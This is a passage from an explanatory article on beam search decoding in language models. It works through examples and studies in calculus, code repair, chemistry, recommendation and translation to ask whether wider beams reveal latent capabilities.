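# Wider beam search in language models and what extra inference compute reveals about their abilities

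## How beam search works and what counts as a latent capability

Given some words, a language model computes how likely each possible next word is. A separate procedure, called decoding, uses those probabilities to produce an answer. Beam search is a decoding procedure that dates from speech recognition in the 1970s. It keeps several partial answers at once and drops the less probable ones as it goes. The number it keeps is called the beam width, or beam size. An engineer can raise the width from 1 to 10 or 100 without changing the model.

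That last fact is why beam width interests people who measure what models can do. In some tasks, a wider beam finds correct answers that ordinary decoding misses, as happens with models trained to solve equations. In other tasks, it changes nothing or makes the answers worse. When a wider beam does find more correct answers, the model itself hasn't changed, so it may already have had an ability that its ordinary output didn't show. Whether it did depends on how the search ranks its candidates and on what we mean by saying a model "can" do something.

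### From probabilities to an answer

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA 1, an early family of models from Meta, has 32,000 of them. At each position the model computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts those numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with everything before it taken as given:

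P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Training sets these probabilities. Developers run a large body of text through the model and adjust its weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next. Fine-tuning is further training for a narrower purpose, often on a smaller set of chosen examples such as worked mathematics problems. Neither process guarantees that probable answers are true. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that no term in the training objective refers to the world: "High probability therefore means typical, not correct." Fine-tuning on correct solutions makes typical answers correct more often, but they can still be wrong, and beam search cannot correct for this.

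Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies*, the documentation for a widely used software library, explains that changing the decoding strategy leaves every trained parameter as it was but can noticeably change the quality of the output. The library's default is greedy decoding, which appends the most probable next token and runs the model again until it produces a token that marks the end. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but choosing the most probable token at each step may not produce the most probable answer overall.

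Sampling is the main alternative. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, divided into one piece per token, with each piece as long as that token's probability. The token the dart hits is the one chosen, so a second run can give a different answer. Engineers usually adjust the probabilities first. A temperature setting exaggerates or flattens the differences between them, and nucleus sampling drops the least likely tokens, keeping only the smallest set whose probabilities reach some total, typically between 0.9 and 0.95.

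### The beam search algorithm

Beam search sits between these two. It is deterministic, like greedy decoding, but it returns several answers. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, set it out in steps that amount to this, for a beam of width k:

1. Run the model on each partial answer in the beam to get a probability for every possible next token.
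2. Extend each partial answer by every token, and give each extension a score: the old score plus the logarithm of the new token's probability.
3. Keep the k extensions with the highest scores, discard the rest, and go back to step 1.

The score is therefore a sum of log-probabilities. Using logarithms doesn't change the ranking, but it avoids a storage problem. The product of several hundred numbers below one soon becomes too small for a computer to store, while the sum of their logarithms does not. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

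With k = 1, the procedure is greedy decoding. With k = 20 and LLaMA 1's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, step 2 produces up to 640,000 extensions, and the procedure keeps 20 of them. The program can ignore most of the extensions because at most k of those kept can come from any one partial answer. It therefore only needs to consider the k best tokens for each partial answer, or k × k candidates in total, and *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) presents the algorithm this way. Scoring every possible answer would be infeasible, since this vocabulary allows about 10^225 sequences of fifty tokens.

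Pruning saves compute, but beam search can't recover an answer it has pruned. As Cooper and colleagues note, an answer must therefore keep a competitive running total at every step. An answer that starts with an unlikely token but is nearly certain after that may have the highest final total and still be pruned at the first step. A wider beam is more likely to keep such answers, but at any practical width beam search only approximates a search for the most probable answer.

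*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* reports that a beam of width k multiplies decoding time by k, and Cooper and colleagues say their own beam-based method takes about as much compute as drawing k samples. A fair comparison for a beam of width 100 is therefore a hundred samples, or some other use of the same compute. A single greedy answer is a much weaker baseline, and a comparison with it alone leaves open whether the beam did anything that repeated sampling would not have done.

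Two details of the procedure matter for anyone comparing results. One is length. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number that is at most one, so the raw score favours short answers. Take a two-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.5, and a four-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.7. The model is more confident at every step of the longer one, yet the totals are 0.25 for the short answer and 0.24 for the long one, and the short one wins. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the length T raised to some power α:

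normalised score = log P(answer) / T^α

With α = 0, this is the raw score. With α = 1, it is the average log-probability per token, which is −0.69 for the short answer and −0.36 for the long one, so the long answer now ranks higher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives a range of 0.6 to 1.0 for α. Because normalisation changes how the search ranks answers, two experiments with the same beam width but different values of α are running different searches.

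The other detail is when to stop searching. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search*, found that common implementations use a first-come, first-served rule, stopping once they have as many finished answers as the beam width, even if other candidates are still in progress. Changing one line of code to let the search run longer improved both translation and news summarisation. They also found that summarisation quality differed greatly between versions of beam search. Papers often report only "beam search, width 10", which is therefore an incomplete description of the experiment.

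### A worked example

Suppose a model can give only five answers to a question, each two tokens long. The first token is A, with probability 0.6, or B, with probability 0.4. If the first token is A, the second is 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the first token is B, the second is 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Length normalisation makes no difference here because all five answers are the same length.

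| Answer | Calculation | Probability | Narrowest beam that lists it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 | 2 |
| A1 | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.30 | 1 |
| A2 | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.24 | 3 |
| A3 | 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.06 | 4 |
| B2 | 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.04 | 5 |

Greedy decoding takes A, because its probability is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, then takes 1 and returns A1. It never scores the continuations of B. A beam of width 2 keeps both A and B after the first step, scores all five extensions, and keeps the best two, B1 with a log-probability of −1.02 and A1 with −1.20. It returns B1, the model's most probable answer. This is an improvement only if B1 is the correct answer.

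Suppose the correct answer is B1. The model gave B1 the highest probability, but greedy decoding failed to find it. This is a search error, and widening the beam fixed it without using any information about which answer was correct.

Now suppose the correct answer is A2. A beam of width 3 includes it in the candidate list, the set of finished answers that the search returns, but ranks it third, behind B1 and A1. This is a model error, because the model gives a wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one. Widening the beam cannot move A2 to first place, since it changes which answers the search finds but not their probabilities. Only a verifier, a check that can tell a correct answer from a wrong one, can pick it out. For a proposed integral, the verifier can differentiate it and compare the result with the original function.

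In the third case, A1 is correct, so greedy decoding gets the question right and a beam of width 2 gets it wrong. The model wrongly assigns B1 a higher probability than A1, but greedy decoding hides this error because it fails to find B1. A wider beam can therefore lower a model's score even when the code has no bugs.

Length bias is also a model error, and the slides for CSCI 5541 NLP, a university course on language processing, list it as a typical one. If the model's probabilities favour answers that are too short, a more thorough search will find those answers more reliably.

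Real cases can be as close as the invented one. Cooper and colleagues prompted a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 1 model with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and computed a probability of 0.143, or about one attempt in seven, that it would continue with the novel's exact words. Greedy decoding produced a slightly different continuation, so a test that relied on it would have recorded that the model did not reproduce the passage. Another near-copy had a probability of 0.148, slightly more than the exact text, so this is a model error when judged by exact wording.

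### What a candidate list can prove

The example also shows why we need two measures. Top-1 accuracy is the share of problems on which the highest-ranked answer is correct. Coverage is the share on which at least one answer in the list is correct. For sets of random samples, researchers usually call coverage pass@k, where k is the number of samples. If A2 is the right answer, the problem counts toward coverage at width 3 but not toward top-1 accuracy.

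Drawing more samples cannot lower coverage, because a correct answer stays in the set once drawn. Widening the beam usually raises coverage too, but it can lower it when an extra partial answer survives one cut and its high-scoring extensions crowd out something a narrower beam would have kept. Top-1 accuracy can rise or fall as compute grows, as the case of A1 shows.

Coverage can far exceed the accuracy of the selected answers, because a correct candidate helps only if something selects it. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) notes that most tasks have no perfect verifier and that imperfect ones let errors through, such as programs that pass the available unit tests but fail additional ones.

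A more basic problem is that at width 5 the list contains every possible answer, so coverage is always 100 per cent. A model that ranked the answers in reverse order would score the same. A correct answer in the list is evidence of an ability only when the list is short compared with the number of answers that a model without the ability might plausibly give. Ten coin flips will produce the right answer to a yes-or-no question at least once in 99.9 per cent of cases, but chance would almost never put a correct answer among ten candidates for an integral whose solution runs to dozens of symbols.

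### Beams over reasoning steps

The beam search described so far works on tokens and ranks candidates by the model's own probabilities. Much recent work on reasoning uses the name for a search over steps, such as sentences of a solution, lines of code or actions in a simulated world, and often ranks them with a scorer other than the model's probabilities. In the version that Xia and colleagues describe, the search generates several candidate next steps at each stage, estimates how promising each one is, and keeps the best few. They report that step-level search is the most common kind because searching token by token takes a lot of compute.

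The scorer can be almost anything that returns a number. Some systems prompt the same model to grade its own steps. Others count how often a step recurs across attempts, or complete the solution several times from a given point and check the results. Many use a process reward model, a second model trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. To train it, people have labelled steps by hand, which is costly, and researchers have also automated the labelling by estimating how often completions from a given step reach the right answer.

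When a token-level beam ranks answers by the model's own probabilities, all the information used to choose an answer comes from the model's weights. If a wider beam then gets more problems right, the weights held both the answer and the preference for it. A step-level beam with a process reward model adds a second set of weights, whose own information about what good mathematics looks like affects the selection at every step. Success at width 16 therefore depends on both models. It may still reveal something about the generating model, which had to propose the correct steps before they could be selected, but the result doesn't show how much.

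### Where beam search survives in 2026

Most people who use a chatbot in 2026 never see text produced by token-level beam search. According to Aboulalaâ, developers have largely abandoned the method for conversation and creative writing, and nucleus sampling is the default in the deployed systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The most probable text is a poor target for open-ended writing because it is the most predictable and tends to be short, bland or repetitive. In an example from the CSCI 5541 NLP slides, beam search with a width of 2 continues a sentence about a trip into town on Saturday morning by repeatedly saying that the writer was going to go to the gym.

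Reasoning systems have also tended to use sampling. Xia and colleagues cite Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by combining long written reasoning with several samples drawn in parallel.

Beam search still suits tasks in which the input largely determines the output, and Aboulalaâ names machine translation, speech recognition and summarisation. In these tasks, the most probable answer is usually close to what the user wants, and variety is of little value. More recently, researchers have also used beam search to measure properties of models. Cooper and colleagues use it to put a lower limit on the probability that a model will reproduce its training text, and *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) uses it to improve estimates of a model's uncertainty about its answers. Both applications use the list of candidates rather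 than just the top one, as does anyone who widens a beam to look for hidden abilities.

### Three readings of "the model can do it"

A latent capability is an ability that a model's fixed weights support but that its ordinary output does not show. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model can acquire only through further training. Like prompting and steering, widening a beam leaves the weights unchanged, so an ability it reveals fits naturally in the latent category. The paper counts a capability as present only if average performance is clearly above a baseline across many questions and holds up under small changes of wording.

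Some researchers would look for capabilities inside the network instead. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts definitions based on behaviour over a stated set of inputs with definitions based on internal computation. Under an internal definition, a model has the ability to add if any circuit in it can add, even if that circuit is never active. Beam search examines only outputs and their probabilities, so it provides at best indirect evidence of capabilities defined this way.

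Under behavioural definitions, "the model can do it" may mean that the model answers correctly unaided, that it answers correctly with a scorer, or that a correct answer occurs somewhere in its output distribution. These claims differ greatly in strength, but people arguing about latent capability often switch between them.

Unaided success is top-1 accuracy under ordinary decoding, which is what a user gets. It is harder to interpret when the decoding is random. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. One model solves six of the tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. Another solves nine of them on some attempts, but none on all four attempts. The second model has the higher ceiling, the share of tasks it solves at least once, but its floor, the share it solves every time, is zero. Which model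 is more capable depends on whether capability means what is possible or what is reliable.

Success with a scorer can mean different things, and the example with five answers shows most of them. If B1 is correct, the model's own probabilities select it without an outside scorer, which is the best evidence of latent capability that a wider beam can offer. If A2 is correct, the model produces the answer but does not rank it highest, so a verifier has to select it. A mechanical check like differentiation contributes no candidates, so it seems fair to credit the model with producing the solution, though not with identifying it as correct. When a process reward model guides each step, the credit is harder to divide, and the defensible claim is about the specific combination of model, scorer and beam width.

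The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible answer, right or wrong, has some chance of appearing. The same is true of a program that picks tokens at random, so a latent capability has to be defined by a threshold on the success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes one. If 128 attempts at a task produce no success, the true success rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about 3/128, or 0.023, and the paper treats a task below that rate as effectively out of the model's reach. A task counts as feasible only if its success rate is sufficiently above zero, a requirement meant to exclude lucky guesses.

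The 0.023 threshold comes from the number of attempts, not from the model. By Cooper and colleagues' arithmetic, an outcome with a probability of 0.01 takes about 300 samples to appear at least once with 95 per cent confidence. Someone with a good verifier could reasonably call such a task solvable with a budget of 300 samples per problem, but not with a budget of ten. Exceeding the threshold is also not enough to show a latent capability. B2, the least probable answer in the worked example, exceeds it with a probability of 0.04, but guessing evenly among the five answers would produce B2 five times as often.

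## Models trained for a task that solve more problems with wider beams

Some of the strongest evidence that a wider beam can find more correct answers comes from calculus. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained a network to integrate functions and solve differential equations, which relate an unknown function to its rate of change. The network was least accurate on second-order equations, which also involve the rate at which that rate changes. With the same weights, it solved 43.0 per cent of them using greedy decoding and 81.2 per cent using a beam of width 50.

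### Calculus as translation

Lample and Charton treated solving a math problem as translating it from one language to another. They wrote each expression as a sequence of symbols with each operator before its operands, so that 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) becomes + 2 × 3 + 5 2 and needs no brackets. The network takes the problem in this notation and generates the solution one token at a time.

Training it took tens of millions of solved problems. Integrating a random function is hard and sometimes impossible, but differentiating one is quick and always works, so Lample and Charton generated most of their data by starting from the answer. For the "backward" set, a program generated a random function, differentiated it, and stored the derivative as the problem and the function as the solution. The "forward" set consisted of random functions that had been successfully integrated by a computer algebra system,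 which is software that manipulates formulas by rule. Another set used integration by parts to derive new integrals from known ones. For differential equations, the program started from a solution containing an arbitrary constant, such as y = x log(c/x), solved for c, and differentiated to eliminate c, which leaves xy′ − y + x = 0. For second-order equations, it started with two constants and repeated these steps to eliminate both.

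The backward set and the two sets of differential equations had 40 million examples each, and the other two had 20 million each. The network was a transformer, like today's language models, but a small one with six layers. Larger versions did no better. Lample and Charton tested it on 5,000 equations kept out of the training data, using length-normalised beam search. The table gives the percentage solved at each width. Its last column, calculated from the others, is the share of greedy decoding's failures that disappear at width 50.

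| Test problems | Width 1 | Width 10 | Width 50 | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order differential equations | 43.0 | 73.0 | 81.2 | 67% |
| First-order differential equations | 77.6 | 90.5 | 94.0 | 73% |
| Integrals, backward | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 81% |
| Integrals, by parts | 96.8 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 84% |
| Integrals, forward | 93.6 | 95.6 | 96.2 | 41% |

Integration scores rose only slightly because greedy decoding already solved close to 100 per cent of the problems, but the wider beam still removed most of the remaining failures on two of the three sets. Most of the gain came by width 10. On second-order equations, the score rose 30 points between widths 1 and 10 and another eight by width 50.

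Beam width also determines whether the network outperforms Mathematica, a commercial computer algebra system. On 500 second-order equations, Mathematica solved 61.6 per cent with a limit of 30 seconds per equation. The network solved 40.8 per cent with greedy decoding and 73.2 per cent with a beam width of 10.

### What the scores count

These figures measure coverage, the share of problems for which at least one candidate in the beam was correct. Lample and Charton checked every candidate by comparing it with the reference solution, substituting it into the differential equation or differentiating it. At width 1 there is only one candidate, so coverage equals top-1 accuracy. At width 50 top-1 accuracy could be much lower than coverage, but Lample and Charton report only coverage.

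The rise from 43.0 to 81.2 per cent may therefore come partly from search errors that the wide beam fixed and partly from model errors, where the model ranked the correct solution, say, twentieth and only the verifier picked it out. The table does not show how much each contributed, but a later audit of the same model tried to separate them.

The difference matters little to someone who just wants equations solved, since checking fifty candidates takes little compute, but it matters more for a claim about the network's ability. The scores show that the network can usually produce a correct solution among fifty candidates. Blind luck can't explain that, because Lample and Charton's counting formula gives about 5 × 10^32 expressions with fifteen operators, even using only the four arithmetic operators. But the scores don't show that the network can tell which candidate is right. Some of the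 gain may also have a less impressive source, with the network getting the general form of a solution right and the fifty candidates including enough small variants that one has the correct sign or coefficient.

Lample and Charton also compare the beam only with a single greedy answer, and they report no test with fifty random samples.

Wider beams probably help partly because the same answer can be written in many ways. For one first-order equation, Lample and Charton print the ten candidates from a beam of width 10. All ten are the same correct solution with the square roots arranged differently or the constant rescaled, so a list of ten candidates may contain only one mathematical idea. Having many equivalent forms can also make a correct answer hard for greedy decoding to find. If a network gives the right solution a total probability of 0.5 but spreads it evenly over ten written forms,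 each form gets 0.05, and a wrong answer with a probability of 0.2 outranks them all. Lample and Charton suggest that beam search matters more for second-order equations because they have more equivalent solutions.

Width helped much less when the test problems didn't resemble the training data. A network trained only on backward integrals solved 18.9 per cent of the forward test set with greedy decoding and 27.5 per cent at width 50. A network trained only on forward integrals solved 10.9 and 17.2 per cent of the backward test set. The wider beam removed only about a tenth of the failures. The backward-trained network had learned that integrating an expression makes it shorter, which is usually true of backward data and usually false of forward data, and it failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin(x). Adding the by-parts data to its training raised its forward score with greedy decoding to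 41.6 per cent, well above the original network's score with a beam of 50. In this case at least, the wide beam mostly brought out abilities that the training data had already covered.

### From training to fine-tuning

Lample and Charton trained their network from random weights, using only mathematics. People who look for latent capabilities are usually interested in models that were trained on a lot of general text and then given some fine-tuning for a task. Fine-tuning on solved examples usually has the same training objective, and decoding can fail in the same ways afterwards. But Lample and Charton's network trained on 40 million examples of one kind of problem, far more than a light fine-tune would involve. Their calculus result shows that greedy decoding can hide much of what a thoroughly trained specialist model can produce. It provides little evidence about whether a general model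 has a hidden skill after light fine-tuning, or before any.

Noorbakhsh, Sulaiman and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Language Models are Symbolic Mathematics Solvers too!*, came close to testing this. They took a version of mBART that translates English into Romanian, with about 610 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on a million of Lample and Charton's examples per task. It solved 92.2 per cent of backward integrals, against 83.4 per cent for a network without pretraining trained on the same examples, but only 17.9 per cent of second-order equations, against 39.9 per cent. They ran every test at beam width 1, though. Width helped Lample and Charton's network most on second-order equations, so a wider beam might have raised the 17.9 per cent considerably, or it might have shown that the fine-tuned model could solve few more of them.

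### Runs that learned and runs that stalled

O'Keeffe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving*, also found that a modest beam helped, though the models were small networks rather than language models. Each network takes an equation as input and chooses an algebraic move, such as subtracting b from both sides. It learns by reinforcement learning, without worked solutions, from a program that rewards moves that make the equation simpler. The test equations include quadratics, cubics, quartics and exponentials that need a change of variables, a substitution that turns the equation into an easier one.

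The beam keeps several partly solved equations at each step. It ranks them mainly by the network's probabilities for the moves so far, with an optional term for the network's estimate of how promising the current equation is. Switching that term on or off changed accuracy by about two points on average in a related set of runs. O'Keeffe's search also merges paths that reach the same equation, so a beam of width 5 holds five different equations, unlike the list of ten rewritten solutions from Lample and Charton's network. A problem counts as solved when a path ends in a root that passes a substitution check, so the beam scores are closer to coverage than to top-1 accuracy.

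O'Keeffe trained eight networks with the same settings but different random seeds and tested them on 91 equations. In the five runs that converged, average accuracy rose from 73 per cent with greedy decoding to 84 per cent at width 5, then levelled off. The three networks whose training stalled solved 0, 1 and 10 per cent of the equations with greedy decoding, and no beam width made up for the failed training.

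The beam's gains depended on what the network had learned. The stalled runs used the same moves and the same substitution check as the others, so they should have improved too if the gains came mostly from search. O'Keeffe also tried searches with no learned network and compared them with a separate group of runs that scored 0.67 with greedy decoding and 0.79 at width 5. The best search without a network solved at most 64 per cent of the equations, even with a budget of 100,000 expansions per equation, while the beam needed at most 250 algebraic steps.

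On a larger set of equations, O'Keeffe examined the internal representations of one stalled network and found that it still grouped equations cleanly by family, with quadratics in one cluster and exponentials in another. The network's difficulty was choosing moves. Someone who defines capability by internal computation could say that it had part of the skill, but widening the beam did not reveal this.

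### Width sweeps in program repair

The clearest tests on models that were both pretrained and fine-tuned come from software repair. Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, studied four models pretrained on computer code. They trained each model further on about 529,000 ordinary bug fixes and then on 4,918 fixes for security vulnerabilities, and tested it on another 672 vulnerability fixes. Following the field's convention, they counted a vulnerability as fixed if any candidate in the beam exactly matched the developers' own fix, so the scores are coverage, in per cent.

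| Model | Width 1 | Width 3 | Width 5 | Width 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 13.5 | 19.0 | 20.2 | 18.7 |
| CodeBERT | 12.5 | 17.3 | 18.9 | 24.6 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 11.5 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 25.4 |
| UniXcoder | 12.9 | 18.1 | 19.7 | 26.1 |

Three of the models roughly doubled their score between width 1 and width 50. CodeT5 peaked near width 5 and then declined slightly. Crowding-out within the beam could explain the decline, but the evidence for this is weak, because the decline amounts to only about ten vulnerabilities and Yadav and Wilson found that scores could differ by a factor of more than one and a half between training seeds. They averaged six networks per result for that reason.

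They also tested the models before the last stage of fine-tuning, when they had been trained on ordinary bug fixes but no vulnerability fixes. UniXcoder then scored 1.9 per cent at width 1 and 11.3 per cent at width 50, a sixfold increase. After the final fine-tuning, it scored 12.9 per cent at width 1. For this model, training on a few thousand relevant examples raised the score slightly more than a fifty-fold increase in width did, and combining the two worked much better than either.

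Yadav and Wilson mainly wanted to clean up the data. The usual collection of vulnerability fixes contained many duplicates, some of them shared between the training and test sets, so models could score well by memorizing the answers. The CodeT5 system's published accuracy was 44 per cent. Without duplicates, and with no extra training on bug fixes, it fell to 9 or 13 per cent, depending on which set the shared examples were removed from. The duplicates seem to have inflated the scores at every width by a similar proportion. In an earlier study that Yadav and Wilson consider contaminated, the same system scored 29.7 per cent at width 1 and 42.8 per cent at width 5, a relative increase of about 44 per cent. The relative increase in their cleaned-up test is about 50 per cent.

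*Pre-trained Model-based Automated Software Vulnerability Repair* (2023) used the data with duplicates, so its scores are too high. Its sweep is also hard to use because UniXcoder scores 35.3 per cent there with 500 candidates, but 40.6 per cent with 50 in another experiment in the same paper. One finding probably still holds, which is that none of the five models fixed any vulnerabilities without being fine-tuned on them. The paper attributes this to the models never having seen the special format for writing a fix. Zero coverage in such a test therefore doesn't show that a model knows nothing about repairing code, because an exact-match check doesn't count knowledge expressed in another form.

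Memory becomes a practical problem with larger models. In *Semantic-guided Search for Efficient Program Repair with Large Language Models*, Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2024) tested five models with one to seven billion parameters, all fine-tuned for repair, on 333 real bugs in Java programs. They counted plausible patches, which pass the available tests, so their measure is a kind of coverage with an imperfect verifier. In the rows marked "4-bit", they had compressed the weights to save memory.

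| Model | Width 10 | Width 25 | Width 50 | Width 100 | Width 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairLlama | 139 | 169 | 160 | 134 | 75 |
| CodeGen-2B | 66 | 80 | 87 | 75 | 38 |
| CodeGen-2B, 4-bit | 64 | 80 | 98 | 107 | 89 |
| InCoder-6B | 77 | 95 | 92 | 61 | 27 |
| InCoder-6B, 4-bit | 77 | 100 | 123 | 114 | 83 |

These models do worse at the widest beams in this table mostly because the graphics card ran out of memory. At width 200, InCoder-6B crashed on nearly 80 per cent of the bugs, and a crash produces no patch. Compression reduced the crashes and moved the peak to a larger width. For CodeGen-2B at width 100, it cut the crash rate from 30 per cent to less than 5 per cent, and the number of plausible patches rose from 75 to 107. How far the curves would climb with unlimited memory is unknown.

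### Chemistry, formulas, puzzles and proofs

A chemistry model can often find the right answer without ranking it first. Retrosynthesis is the task of working out which ingredients would produce a given molecule. *Accelerating the inference of string generation-based chemical reaction models for industrial applications* (2024) reports results for a transformer trained on this task, using a standard collection of about 50,000 reactions. The recorded answer was the model's first candidate for 52.1 per cent of molecules, among the first five for 82.1 per cent, and among the first 25 for 94.1 per cent. Chemists can often make a molecule in several ways, but only the recorded one counts as correct, so some of the first candidates marked wrong may be valid.

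A wider beam doesn't always produce a more useful list for the person reading it. *Margin-calibrated Classifier Guidance for Property-driven Synthesis Planning* (2026) tested whether a retrosynthesis model would propose a reaction of a requested type in 100 predictions. Widening the beam from 10 to 20 raised the success rate from 49.5 to about 63 per cent. But the average rank of the suitable predictions fell from about 12th to 21st, and the share of cases with a suitable prediction in the top ten dropped from 54.6 to 42.3 per cent. That share must include only cases where the model found a suitable reaction, because 54.6 is more than 49.5. As a share of all cases, it is about 27 per cent at both widths. By this calculation, the wider beam found more suitable reactions but put practically none of the additional ones in the top ten.

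Wider beams help some trained models only slightly. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) examined a transformer that does symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits a set of data points. Increasing the beam width from 1 to 32 brought only small gains. In a larger test at width 32, the model found correct formulas for 6,125 of 10,000 problems. Most were among the first three candidates and almost none came after the fifteenth, even though the model still failed on nearly 39 per cent of the problems.

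The cases so far mostly report coverage. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) reports top-1 accuracy for a model that fills in Sudoku grids. This is more informative about the model itself because the beam search returns only the most probable answer it has found, with no verifier to choose among the candidates. Widening the beam from 1 to 3 raised the share of completely solved puzzles by about four points, and widening it from 3 to 5 added a similar amount. The total gain of about eight points is far smaller than the 38 in Lample and Charton's table, but each point is better evidence of an ability that greedy decoding had hidden.

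In formal proof, a wide search may not have time to go deep. A model working in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, proposes tactics, which are commands that move the proof forward. *Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants* (2019) varied the number of candidate tactics per step for a model tested on 13,137 theorems. The success rate, which is again a form of coverage because the proof assistant checks the result, rose up to 20 candidates and then dropped. The paper suggests that the model probably spent too long in unpromising branches. *LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving Hinges on Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) found that smaller beams tended to produce deeper proofs with a language model limited to 600 expansions per theorem. When the total budget is fixed, each extra branch uses up steps that could have extended another,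 so a fall in the success rate at large widths may reflect the budget more than the model.

### How fine-tuning leaves good answers open to pruning

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BEAR*, offer an explanation for why a model trained on correct answers can give one of them a high probability and the search can still discard it. They studied product recommendation, a commercial use of language models. They fine-tuned models from Meta's Llama family to read a list of things a customer has bought and write the title of the next one. A beam of width 10 then produced ten recommendations.

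Their illustration uses a beam of width 2 and a customer whose next item is "Bocchi the Rock!". The model gives this title a probability of 0.23, more than any other. But its first token, "Bocchi", has a probability of only 0.25, while "A" has 0.45 and "The" has 0.30, so the search keeps those two and drops the best answer at the first step.

The common words rank higher because the probability of an opening is the sum of the probabilities of all the titles that start with it. "The" can be a likely opening even if no single title starting with it is likely, while almost all of the probability of "Bocchi" comes from one title.

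Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing specific to prevent this. It minimises the following loss for each correct answer:

loss = −log P(answer) = −[log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + …]

The fine-tuning loss on the title depends only on the product of its token probabilities. Suppose we split the title into "Bocchi" and the rest. Probabilities of 0.25 and 0.92 give the same loss as 0.48 and 0.48, about 1.47, because both pairs multiply to about 0.23. A beam of width 2 prunes the title in the first case. In the second it is certain to keep "Bocchi", because the other first tokens share the remaining 0.52 and at most one of them can be above 0.48. Fine-tuning gives no extra weight to an early token that is about to fall below the beam's cut-off.

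Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens in real shopping data. They looked at cases where the correct item was among the ten most probable titles overall, so a perfect search at the same width would have listed it. Beam search lost it in more than 80 per cent of those cases, including 88 per cent for books and 84 per cent for toys. In over 70 per cent of the losses, at least one token of the correct title was not among the ten most probable continuations of the words before it. In the rest, every token was among the ten, but the partial title ranked below extensions of other partial titles and was dropped.

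The remedy is to tell the training process where the cut-off is. For a beam of width B, Yang and colleagues take the probability of the B-th most likely token at each position, β, and compare it with the probability of the correct token:

margin = log β − log P(correct token | earlier tokens)

A positive margin means that the search is certain to prune the correct answer at that step. The method, BEAR, adds to the usual loss a penalty that rises with this margin, using a smooth function so that training can work with it. The penalty takes little extra compute because ordinary fine-tuning already computes all the probabilities it needs. Running a full beam search for every training example is more exact because it also catches cases where other partial titles displace the correct one, but it took over four times as long.

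BEAR reduced wrongful pruning by about 25 per cent on average and improved the standard measures of recommendation quality by 12.5 per cent over the best competing methods. These are relative gains on small numbers. For books, the correct item appeared among the ten recommendations in 3.0 per cent of cases, against 2.4 per cent for the best competitor. The catalogue had 6,344 books, so ten random picks would have included the correct one about 0.16 per cent of the time.

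BEAR changes the model's weights, which both raises the overall probability of correct items and protects them from pruning. Its better scores are therefore weak evidence about what the ordinarily fine-tuned model could already do. The count of pruned items is much more direct evidence, because each is a correct title that the original model had ranked among its ten best but the search pruned. A wider beam could recover some of them without retraining. For example, if the first token of a title ranks fifteenth, a beam of width 15 or more will keep it at the first step.

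Product titles are probably an unusually bad case for beam search, because they are short and the first word often does little to predict the rest. In mathematics, pooling can help beam search instead. If ten correct ways of writing a solution all begin with the same token, that token has the combined probability of all ten, and even a narrow beam is likely to keep it.

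## Whether the search or the model is at fault

A wrong answer can come from a search error, which a wider beam can fix, or a model error, which it can't. To tell the two apart, researchers have tested translation models with exact search, which always finds the model's most probable output. For calculus, they checked up to 500 candidates per problem to see where the correct ones ranked. In both fields, the model's ranking was the bigger problem.

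### Wider beams, worse translations

Before neural networks took over machine translation, engineers could expect a wider beam to improve the result, and they often used widths of 100 to 500. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that this was not true of neural systems. They widened the beam in systems built at Edinburgh for eight language pairs and measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. In almost every case, BLEU rose and then fell as the beam widened. The best width was 4 for Czech to English and about 30 for English to Romanian. Length normalisation moved the best width to between 30 and 50 for nearly all pairs, but quality still fell at larger widths.

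The main cause was that the translations got shorter. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, worked out why, using a model that translates Chinese news into English. A translation ends when the model produces an end token, and a wider beam is more likely to keep an early end token with a fairly low probability. Wider beams therefore produced more short candidates, and the raw score's bias towards short answers put them at the top. BLEU penalises this heavily. If the output is a fraction r of the reference length, and r is below 1, BLEU multiplies the score by

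e^(1 − 1/r)

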